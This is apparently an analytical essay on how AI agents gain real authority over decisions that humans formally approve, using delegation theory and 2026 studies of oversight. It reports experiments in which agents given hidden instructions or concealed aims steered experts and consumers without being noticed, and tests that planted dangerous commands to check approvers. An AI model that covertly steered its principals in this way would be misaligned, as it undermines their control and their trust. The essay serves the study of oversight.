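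In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before using AI, while using it and after its removal. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-validated measure than the adenoma detection rate.

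| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its original rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results while they were using it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

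The designs also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear after the AI is gone. That would be of little help to a finance chief who receives AI-written plans every week, because she, like the Polish doctors, is still using AI.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish result justifies concern, but nobody has established that using AI caused the decline. Finding growths on a screen is a different skill from judging a business plan, so we can infer little from these studies about how fast an executive's judgement might fade.

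### When AI makes checking cheaper

AI can also make checking easier by explaining its work, running tests or supplying a proof. In the model, this raises E, whereas workload and lost skill lower it. Faster discovery also weakens the effect of urgency. If the principal's initial discovery rate doubles to one a day, the limits for immediate approval fall from 3 and 18 days to 1.5 and 9 days.

An explanation saves an approver effort only if she can test it faster than she could do the analysis herself. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt they are sufficient. They point out that users seldom study every detail of an explanation, which may be wrong and can increase unwarranted trust.

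Tests and proofs work best when someone can specify in advance what makes an answer correct, and checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Software can check a staff rota against the rules on working hours, or a set of accounts against bank records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties like these, which don't require judgement. The approver then doesn't need to verify them herself, so her skill and free time matter less.

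For some problems, software can even prove that no better option exists, which most hard information can't show. Suppose a company wants the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses, and shipping costs rise in proportion to the quantity. This is a linear programming problem. An agent can submit its plan with a set of prices for the goods and the warehouse space, and simple arithmetic on those prices proves that no other plan costs less. But the proof covers only the costs and limits entered, so if the freight forecast is wrong, another plan may cost less.

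Tests have the same limitation, which people can easily forget. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have overlooked the same problem in both, so a test from an independent source is stronger evidence that the code is correct. Bainbridge raised a similar problem with automatic alarms. They watch for rare faults better than a bored operator does, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working.

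Making checking easier helps much less with acquisitions, senior appointments and long-term investments, because the important claims are often soft information and the outcome may take years to appear. Short-term sales forecasts fall in between. The approver may be unable to check today's forecast, but she soon learns how accurate last month's was. This improves her estimate of how far she can trust the agent (α) without making her better informed about today's choice (E).

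Most large decisions involve both kinds of claim. For the new plant, software could check the builders' quotes in minutes but could not settle how much demand there would be. The finance chief would still benefit from the automated checks if she spent the time saved on the demand forecast, but if she used it to approve more plans, she would know no more about demand than before.

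## Experiments on people who keep the final say

Many questions in an investment plan have more than one reasonable answer, and the finance chief's AI agent will usually have chosen answers before she reads the plan. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of who settles such questions. Their paper, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

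### The farm cooperative

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave the same job to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. The board of a fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to extend its subsidised advisory service to every farm or end it. About 40% of members had signed up, and the service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth keeping, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The board did not say how to measure productivity.

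Each analyst spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. They had to make four choices along the way, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
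| Method of comparison | Changes over time at enrolled and other farms | Levels at enrolled and other farms, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Competent analysts could disagree on each of these. For example, if well-run farms are the most likely to enrol, an analyst who compares levels could attribute pre-existing differences to the service. Comparing changes removes any constant difference, but it is misleading if the enrolled farms were already improving faster.

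Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose the estimate starts at 3.5% and each of the four choices raises or lowers it by one point. Of the 16 possible combinations, five give 5.5% or more, five give 1.5% or less, and six land in the board's range. Without making an error, an agent could produce an estimate of 7.5% by always favouring the higher option, or −0.5% by always favouring the lower one.

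For each analyst and each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

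### Why the coin flip reveals influence

Researchers usually study reliance on AI by comparing people's decisions with a correct answer. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Neither definition works when both options are defensible.

The rate at which people agree with an agent doesn't measure its influence. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare and the rest would choose another measure, whatever the agent recommended. An agent that always recommended yield per hectare would have an agreement rate of 80% but no influence.

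The agent favours yield per hectare for a random half of the analysts and yield per unit of cost for the other half, so the two groups don't differ systematically in anything else. If the agent has no influence, 80% of each group chooses yield per hectare, and agreement with the agent is 80% in one group and 20% in the other, or 50% on average. If the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the agent caused the difference.

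Let a be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favours A, and b the share who choose A when it favours B. The agent's effect is a − b, and the average agreement rate is

(1 + a − b)/2

Herdağdelen and colleagues found 86% agreement on the four analytical choices, which corresponds to an effect of 72 percentage points (p < 0.001).

The effect also measures real authority. Some analysts would have chosen A whatever the agent advised, some would have chosen B regardless, and the rest followed the advice. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip decided an estimated 72% of the choices. If a few people did, the share was higher. A single signed plan can't show whether the approver would have signed the opposite plan, but the trial could estimate this across a group.

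The result also fits into Aghion and Tirole's model. An AI that always has a favourite gets its way whenever the principal is uninformed. An informed principal makes her own choice, which here matches the AI's coin-flip favourite half the time. The agreement rate is therefore 1 − E/2, so a rate of 86% implies a checking probability E of 0.28. Since no option was best, being informed here means only that the principal has a preference she keeps after hearing the agent's argument.

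### What the analysts chose

Some analysts had already taken a position when the agent gave its view. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched sides. This was 53 percentage points more than when it agreed, which implies that only about 7% would have switched anyway. The estimate probably rests on few cases, because the agent stated its view first in 77% of the 200 decisions, leaving fewer than 50 in which an analyst could have spoken first.

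In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently. KIberblick compares the agent's role to that of an anchor. In the anchoring effect, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, the first figure or proposal tends to keep later discussion close to it. On this account, many analysts had no view for the agent to overturn, and its argument supplied one.

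The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The implied 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. The agent's lean also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.110).

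The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the leans on those choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend rolling out or discontinuing the service. The predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes and there were only 50 analysts, so the exact figure is uncertain. But one would expect such an effect when the board has set a threshold and each choice moves the estimate. An analyst could reject the agent's advice on the recommendation and still make the recommendation that its earlier advice led to.

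### What the analysts wrote afterwards

When the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some of them almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident as the others.

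The agent argued in the open, and the analysts later remembered most of their decisions accurately. The economist Alex Imas, quoted by 新智元, therefore goes too far in describing the agent's influence as classic subliminal manipulation. People who find an argument convincing usually repeat it without saying who made it, and they can reasonably regard the conclusion as theirs. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether their participants "were persuaded or went along".

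The results show that a written justification is poor evidence of who settled a question. Turner, a data scientist, similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The board of a real cooperative would have received a plausible report in the analyst's own words, usually with no mention of the agent. Its confidence interval would have covered chance variation in the data, but not the possibility that an equally defensible method would give a different answer. The board would have held formal authority over a recommendation that depended heavily on coin flips.

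### How far the result extends

The analysts may have had good reason to go along with the agent. If two options are both defensible, the agent's preferred option is worth almost as much to the analyst as their own, so α is close to 1. The model then predicts that even a diligent principal will check very little. This argument holds for each choice alone, but the four choices together could move the estimate across the board's threshold. An analyst who accepted each one as harmless could therefore lose control of the conclusion without accepting a bad argument.

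The hidden instructions probably made the agent more insistent than usual. In separate test runs, an uninstructed agent nearly always made the same choices, but it might argue for its preferences less forcefully. The 72-point effect therefore applies to an agent told to take a side and isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. The case is still realistic, because a vendor or a division manager could give a company's agent such instructions.

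Only 50 people took part, and they worked on one task with synthetic data and no real consequences. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who knew farming might have had firmer views on what productivity should mean.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before seeing the data prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The delay hardly matters for an effect as large as 72 points, and it doesn't affect the coin flips, but it is a stronger reason for caution about the borderline results on the final recommendation.

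The trial also lacked a group that worked with a human adviser. A persuasive colleague who argued for one side might have had as much influence, so the results don't show that people defer to AI more than to other people. But an AI agent can take part in every step of an analysis, and in thousands of analyses at once.

### The analysts who worked without AI

Another 11 analysts did the job without AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

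These analysts chose to work without the agent, so the comparison was not randomised. They may have been less skilled, less motivated or less practised with current tools than the 50 who used it. The percentages correspond to six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the agent may have caused only part of it.

If the agent did prevent errors, it improved the parts of the work that have right answers, but it also took over many of the judgment calls. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would then prefer the AI-assisted reports but couldn't detect a transfer of real authority, because choosing one defensible method over another is not a mistake.

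### Nicolai Foss's reading

The management scholar Nicolai Foss interpreted the trial through Aghion and Tirole's distinction in a November 2026 essay, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*, whose argument Heil (2026) summarises in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. Foss suggests that an AI agent can take the place of a well-informed subordinate, since it "can exercise substantial influence over a decision without formally making that decision".

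Foss notes that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. The agent in the trial fits that description, since its preferences came from coin flips and it gained nothing when an analyst agreed with it. It still acquired real authority over most of the analytical choices.

According to Foss, human oversight requires expertise, independent judgement and effective authority. Expertise means knowing what would make a recommendation questionable. Independent judgement means considering alternatives before accepting the AI's framing. Effective authority includes enough time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve. Foss thinks the trial is most relevant to independent judgement. The analysts had passed a test of causal inference, could examine the data and faced no penalty for disagreeing with the agent, yet they usually adopted its view.

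Heil, who runs workshops on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, describes one in which participants checked that an answer's sources existed but not whether anyone had updated them in 2026, and nobody had. They tested the answer only within the terms the AI had set. This is a single anecdote, but an approver could easily make the same mistake with a freight forecast by confirming that it cites real data without asking which years the data cover.

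Foss does not treat the 86% as a general rate of deference, and accepts that following an AI can improve a decision by introducing better assumptions or catching errors. Foss is concerned about organisations that count approvals as if they were independent assessments. If three departments recommend the same investment after consulting the same AI system, they may agree because they all took premises from it, and the board might then be relying on a single opinion.

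### When the advice can be wrong

In the cooperative's case, following the agent could not be a mistake, so that trial can't show whether people notice bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment, published in September 2026, in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested this. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be best.

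Participants rated the options, consulted an AI adviser and rated them again. One version of the adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that participants would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. Multiplying the odds by five would raise a 20% chance of preferring it to 56%. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones.

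Most participants still found the misaligned advisers helpful.

| Decisions | Neutral adviser | Adviser with a hidden aim | Adviser with a hidden aim and influence tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an adviser is sound. Suppose a company thinks its adviser is equally likely to be neutral or to have a hidden aim. If a user who consulted it on a financial decision calls it helpful, the chance of a hidden aim falls only from 50% to 47%. A complaint raises the chance to 84%, but few users complain. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. But a company that judged α by its managers' satisfaction with their AI agent could also read too much into that satisfaction.

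In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals with varying data science experience work on a hiring assessment used by a large US company. All of them used the same AI agent and described their thoughts aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the assessment.

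These professionals chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated heavily may have been weaker at the task to begin with. Even so, the pattern seems to conflict with the Anthropic trial, where IT之家 reports that the agent's influence did not reliably vary with participants' experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. The difference in tasks may explain this, because expertise helps people recognise an invalid solution but may not give them a reason to resist a good argument for a valid one. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit from expertise, because 90% of its participants rated themselves as proficient or expert.

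Expertise does not always protect people from being misled, even when there is a right answer. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a very small group, and if the researchers chose them based on the same readings, some may just have been lucky without the software. In another experiment the site describes, estate agents' valuations followed manipulated listing prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it, citing the property's features and their own judgement.

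Managers' reviews can also depend on what a company calls its AI. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group showed managers in human resources and finance identical pieces of work, labelled as coming from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers reviewed the work less carefully when they thought of the AI as a co-worker, although the label did not make the work better or easier to check. Managers may have taken the label as a sign that somebody had already vetted the system, which would be a sensible inference in some companies but had no basis here. Giving an agent a job title could therefore reduce the checking probability even if the agent itself stays the same.

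Explanations did not obviously help people resist advice in these experiments. In the Anthropic trial, the agent influenced the analysts through the reasons it gave, which they later reused as their own. Neither that trial nor the experiment by Sabour and colleagues varied the reward for a good decision, so neither can show whether higher stakes would have made people more careful.

### Too little reliance

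People can also do worse by ignoring good advice. If an AI is right 90% of the time and an employee working alone is right 75% of the time, an employee who always accepts the AI's advice will be wrong in 10% of cases because of over-reliance, while one who always refuses it will be wrong in 25%.

Clear evidence that people can rely too little on advisers comes from experiments with human advisers. In Fehr and colleagues' card game, principals often kept decisions they would have profited from delegating. Unlike the Anthropic participants, they played for points that depended on their choices, and they knew that the agent preferred a different card. An approver may therefore rely too little on an adviser with an obvious conflict of interest and too much on one that seems to have no interests.

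The 11 analysts who declined the agent's help may be another example, if that help would have prevented their errors. The experts in the hiring assessment are harder to classify. They completed less because they checked more, which was a good use of their time only if the errors they avoided would have done more harm than leaving the work undone. The people who completed more had a higher share of invalid solutions, but an employer who measured only output would have preferred them.

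### Senior executives and repeated decisions

These experiments show that people with the right to disagree with an AI can still have little effect on the result, and that this doesn't show in their confidence or their explanations. The participants were mostly analysts, middle managers and members of the public making one or a few decisions. None of the experiments followed senior executives through a series of decisions they were accountable for.

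Executives might exercise more control than the analysts did, because they know their business and have more to lose. For the busy principal with a fully informed AI, doubling the stakes would double her probability of checking from 0.133 to 0.267, but she would still accept the AI's preferred option almost three-quarters of the time.

Executives might also have less control than the analysts did. The analysts worked beside the agent and could have questioned it at each of the four choices, whereas an executive often receives a finished plan that no longer shows those choices. *Beyond Black Boxes*, a randomised trial of an AI adviser for strategy, comes closer to executives' work. It compares the adviser with general AI assistance and with no AI, and looks at decision-makers' beliefs, confidence and the quality of their theories. A person could improve on all of these and still be unable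 to notice a bad recommendation.

In principle, an executive can learn from repeated decisions how far to trust the agent, but large decisions are too rare for her to learn quickly. Suppose she wants to distinguish an agent whose recommendations succeed 80% of the time from one whose recommendations succeed 60% of the time. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the worse agent, she needs about 29 outcomes. At four major investments a year, that takes more than seven years, even if each result is known at once. The vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

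## Telling delegation from abdication

A finance chief who approves hundreds of recommendations a year can't examine them all, and in Aghion and Tirole's model she would be wrong to try. Her reliance on an AI agent becomes abdication in practice when she still has the right to refuse but has lost the ability to notice and stop a bad recommendation. A company can test for this by asking whether a particular approver would notice a seriously bad recommendation and be able to stop the plan in time.

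### What the test requires

The company has to decide what counts as seriously bad before it sees any plan. The manufacturer might define it as any site that would leave the company at least $5 million worse off than building nothing. The site worth $7 million would then be approved, even though a better one existed. An approver who had to catch every second-best proposal would need to know as much as the agent, and the company would then gain little from using an agent.

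She can learn of the problem without reading the plan. A colleague might mention the port closure, or accounting software might flag an unusual forecast. She can stop the plan if her refusal would take effect, which it wouldn't if a division had already signed the contracts. She acts in time if her refusal still prevents most of the loss.

Strength in one part doesn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose she would notice 80% of seriously bad recommendations, could stop 90% of those she noticed, and would act soon enough on 70% of those. She would then stop about half of all seriously bad recommendations in time. Training that let her notice every one would raise this only to 63%.

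An approver can pass the test and still have little real authority. If the finance chief would block the two ruinous sites but approve any of the other three, the agent chooses among those three. She has nonetheless guaranteed the company at least $2 million, which may be worth the small amount of time she spends.

The test matters even if the agent hardly ever makes a serious mistake. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 would lose $20 million. The average loss is $2,000 per recommendation, so a review that costs more than this isn't worth having. The company should then let the agent act alone and tell the board so. If it keeps an approver who would miss the one bad plan, it pays for her time while the board believes that somebody is watching. The company also needs evidence that the rate is one in 10,000, and an approver who notices nothing can't supply it.

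### Four ways to reach the same signature

An approver can sign a plan in four quite different states of knowledge.

| | What she knows | What happens to a seriously bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agreement | The recommended option is at least as good as the others | She refuses it |
| Reasonable unread approval | Little about this plan, but she has independent evidence about the agent | Another check alerts her and she stops it |
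| Deliberate restraint | She would prefer another option, but the difference is small | She overrules the agent |
| De facto abdication | Too little about the plan or the agent to spot the problem | She signs it |

An approver who has independent evidence that an AI agent is reliable can reasonably approve its recommendations without reading them. This is still rubber-stamping, but it is often the best use of her time. The evidence has to be about the system she is using now, because last year's model's record may not apply to its replacement.

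Aghion and Tirole describe deliberate restraint in their discussion of reputation. A superior with many subordinates may want them to believe that she will intervene only when it matters. She therefore lets some proposals through even though she knows of a better option, and overrules only those that would do real harm. Aghion and Tirole call this "different from rubber-stamping" because she knows what she is giving up. It works only in a continuing relationship, because in a single decision she would overrule the subordinate whenever she knew of a better option, and the subordinate would expect her to.

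An AI agent that can investigate with almost no effort gives her no such reason to hold back. She might still hold back because the disruption of changing the plan would outweigh the benefit, or because a division manager prepared it with the agent and she wants to preserve that manager's initiative. From outside, years of restraint look the same as abdication, but a restrained approver can say which option she would have preferred and how bad a proposal would have to be before she stepped in.

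### When a loan of authority can't be recalled

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that subordinates' decision rights are "loaned, not owned". A boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. In their account, owners can give it away permanently only by selling that part of the business. Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, let a principal give up formal authority irrevocably by contract.

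A boss can still promise not to interfere, and the subordinate will believe her if she would lose more than she gained by breaking the promise. Suppose that overruling one project would save her 0.3 today, but the subordinate would then lose his initiative, which is worth 0.05 a year to her. If she values each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's, his future initiative is worth 0.45 and she keeps her promise. At 80%, his future initiative is worth only 0.20 and she breaks the promise.

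The boss of an AI agent doesn't face this penalty and can withdraw the agent's permissions in minutes, so the authority she lends it is easier to take back than authority lent to a human subordinate. But she needs a reason to take it back and another way to get the work done. If the analysts who used to compare sites have left and nobody remaining could write a plan, she still has the right to withdraw the permissions, but doing so would leave the company with no investment plans.

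Reversal can also become too expensive. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent start work and can stop it later at a cost. She steps in only if the loss she would prevent is larger than that cost. Suppose cancelling a plant costs $1 million before construction starts and $12 million once the builders have laid the foundations. An approver who knows of a flaw that would lose $10 million has reason to cancel before construction but not after the foundations are laid. If the flaw would lose $20 million, she has reason to cancel at either stage.

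### What misplaced trust costs

A principal can lose control of a decision simply by trusting the agent too much. In the worked example with a fully informed AI and a cost coefficient of 3, her payoff is

E + (1 − E)α − 1.5E²

She sets her checking probability, E, to (1 − α)/3 based on what she believes α to be, but her payoff depends on the true α. If she thinks α is negative, she refuses everything she hasn't checked. Her payoff is then E − 1.5E², so she sets E to one-third, which maximizes it.

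| α she believes in | True α | E | Payoff | Payoff with a correct belief | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.280 | 0.307 | 0.027 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.133 | −0.327 | 0.167 | 0.493 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.627 | 0.460 |

If α is 0.2, the agent serves her much worse than she thinks, but she loses only 0.027 of the best project's value by her mistake. She checks too rarely, but she is still right to sign proposals she hasn't checked. If α is −0.5, she is wrong to sign them, and her loss is about 18 times as large. If the best project is worth $10 million, she loses about $270,000 per decision in the first case and $4.9 million in the second.

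Too much suspicion does nearly as much damage as too much trust. A principal who wrongly believes that a good agent is harmful loses 0.460, because she refuses proposals that would have earned her 0.6 on average. So a company can't solve the problem by telling its approvers to trust AI less.

These figures support a test that concentrates on serious errors, and so does the fact that α is only an average. An agent with an α of 0.6 might make 95% of its proposals worth about 0.9 each, while the other 5% lose five times what the best project earns. If the principal could recognise only those 5%, refusing them would raise her average from 0.60 to 0.85, not counting the effort of finding them. By comparison, checking at her usual level of effort adds 0.027 in the basic example.

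Trust also limits what a principal can learn. If she puts α at 0.95, she checks with probability 0.017, so she becomes informed about fewer than 2 decisions in 100. If one proposal in ten is seriously bad and she recognises it whenever she is informed, she has about a 15% chance of discovering even one bad proposal over 100 decisions. A principal who puts α at 0.6 has a 74% chance.

She may eventually learn from the results that she was wrong. The accounts will show if a plant loses money, but if it earns $7 million, they won't show that another site would have earned $10 million. The model also covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out the value of today's check for later decisions. A principal who expects to use the same agent for years should check somewhat more than (1 − α)/3, especially early on.

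### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Companies can easily count how often their approvers reject or change an agent's recommendations, but this override rate doesn't measure how many bad recommendations the approvers miss. Suppose two departments each have an override rate of 2%. In one, 2% of the agent's recommendations are seriously bad and the approver catches all of them. In the other, 20% are seriously bad and the approver catches a tenth of them, so 18% of all recommendations go through and do harm.

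A principal can lose much of her control even if she overrules the agent fairly often. If only two projects are worth considering and she believes α is 0.6 when it is really 0.2, she will overrule about 11% of proposals, although the agent's choice differs from hers in 80% of cases.

A falling intervention rate may reflect a better agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions by the company's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct, but the figures don't rule out that they were also paying less attention.

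The self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole warn about can also distort the override rate if an AI agent remembers past refusals or if its developer trains it on approvals. Suppose the finance chief has turned down several coastal sites and the agent stops listing coastal sites. Her override rate falls because her preferences shape the proposals, so she has more control than the rate suggests. But the agent might instead have learned which weak forecasts she never questions. The rate would also fall then, but she would have less control.

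### Other measures of real authority

Aghion and Tirole propose several further measures, which they say need much more careful work. One is the organisation's structure, including how many subordinates each superior has and how many layers of supervision there are. The equivalent for AI is the number of proposals per approver per day. Companies already have this figure, and it can show that careful review is impossible. It can't show that review is happening, because an approver with a light workload may still sign everything without reviewing it.

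Questionnaires are weaker evidence, because people can consider a recommendation their own even when an agent has shaped it, as many analysts did in the randomised trial.

Aghion and Tirole also suggest checking whom past decisions suit, for example whether managers keep approving projects that appeal to the engineers who recommend them. An AI agent may have no interests to compare with the results, but a company can check whether its decisions change when the vendor replaces the model. If, in the month of an update, the company starts choosing sites for their early opening dates instead of their cheap land, and nothing else has changed, the model was probably determining the choice. This works only if the company makes enough similar decisions for a shift to stand out.

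The last suggestion is to find out whom outsiders try to persuade. If suppliers start writing their bids to suit the company's AI agent instead of its procurement director, they evidently believe the agent decides. They could be wrong, but they have money at stake and no reason to go along with the director's view of her own influence.

### Planted errors and approval times

The most direct way to test whether an approver would notice a seriously bad recommendation is to give her one, with a safeguard that keeps it from taking effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment, where the agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

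Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. They knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in a low figure. Even if developers at work caught four times as large a share of such commands, they would still miss nearly half.

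Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate is compatible with careful review. The planted command is better evidence that users can approve a request without reviewing it carefully. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A single override rate for both kinds of request would hide this difference.

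Testing an approver with planted errors takes many trials. She would have to catch 14 out of 14 before a company could be 95% confident that she catches more than 80%. That is feasible for someone who handles expense claims, but not for an executive who decides on four major investments a year. The planted errors must also resemble those the agent might make, because an approver who spots a missing zero may not notice that a freight forecast leaves out a closed port.

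Approval times are easier to collect, but they can only show that a reviewer didn't read a plan properly. Nobody can read nine pages in 40 seconds, but a plan that took much longer to approve may have sat unopened for most of that time.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found this problem in data on 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The longer times may not reflect greater care, because between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

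Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that requests waited longer in a growing queue while reviewers inspected them less. They acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly, and the agents may have improved during the seven months. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, since it gives reviewers less to comment on. But approval followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that improvement in the agents isn't the whole explanation. General leniency doesn't fit the data, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' requests at a given review.

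### How Claude Code users divide the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who decides what in ordinary use, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

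A user who leaves 80% of the execution to the agent is delegating rather than abdicating if they would notice a bad result. Someone who decides what counts as finished can often run the program and see whether it does the job. This check helps less with faults that don't show when the program runs, such as a security hole.

Users who knew their subject delegated more. Claude took about five actions in response to a typical instruction from a novice and about 12 in response to one from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. When something went wrong, novices gave up without writing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The amount a person delegates is therefore a poor sign of abdication, because the people who delegated most were also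 better at recovering when a session went wrong.

A model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the ratings may partly reflect how confidently a user wrote. The percentages also weight every decision equally, although one command that deletes a database can matter more than a dozen planning decisions. And the classifier may credit a user with a choice that Claude's argument produced, as often happened in the randomised trial.

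*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* finds that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, and that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

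That is close to the test proposed here, but being in a position to intervene helps little if the person doesn't notice the problem. Only 32% of a large sample of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they corrected Claude in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed correcting. People who stay for 750 sessions also differ from those who quit early, so experience may not explain the whole change.

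The length of a turn also matters, because a user who returns at the end of a long one can only undo what has happened. Half of Claude's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. Undoing an action is usually possible, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its wider developer platform are irreversible. On that platform, humans were involved in 67% of actions in complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks.

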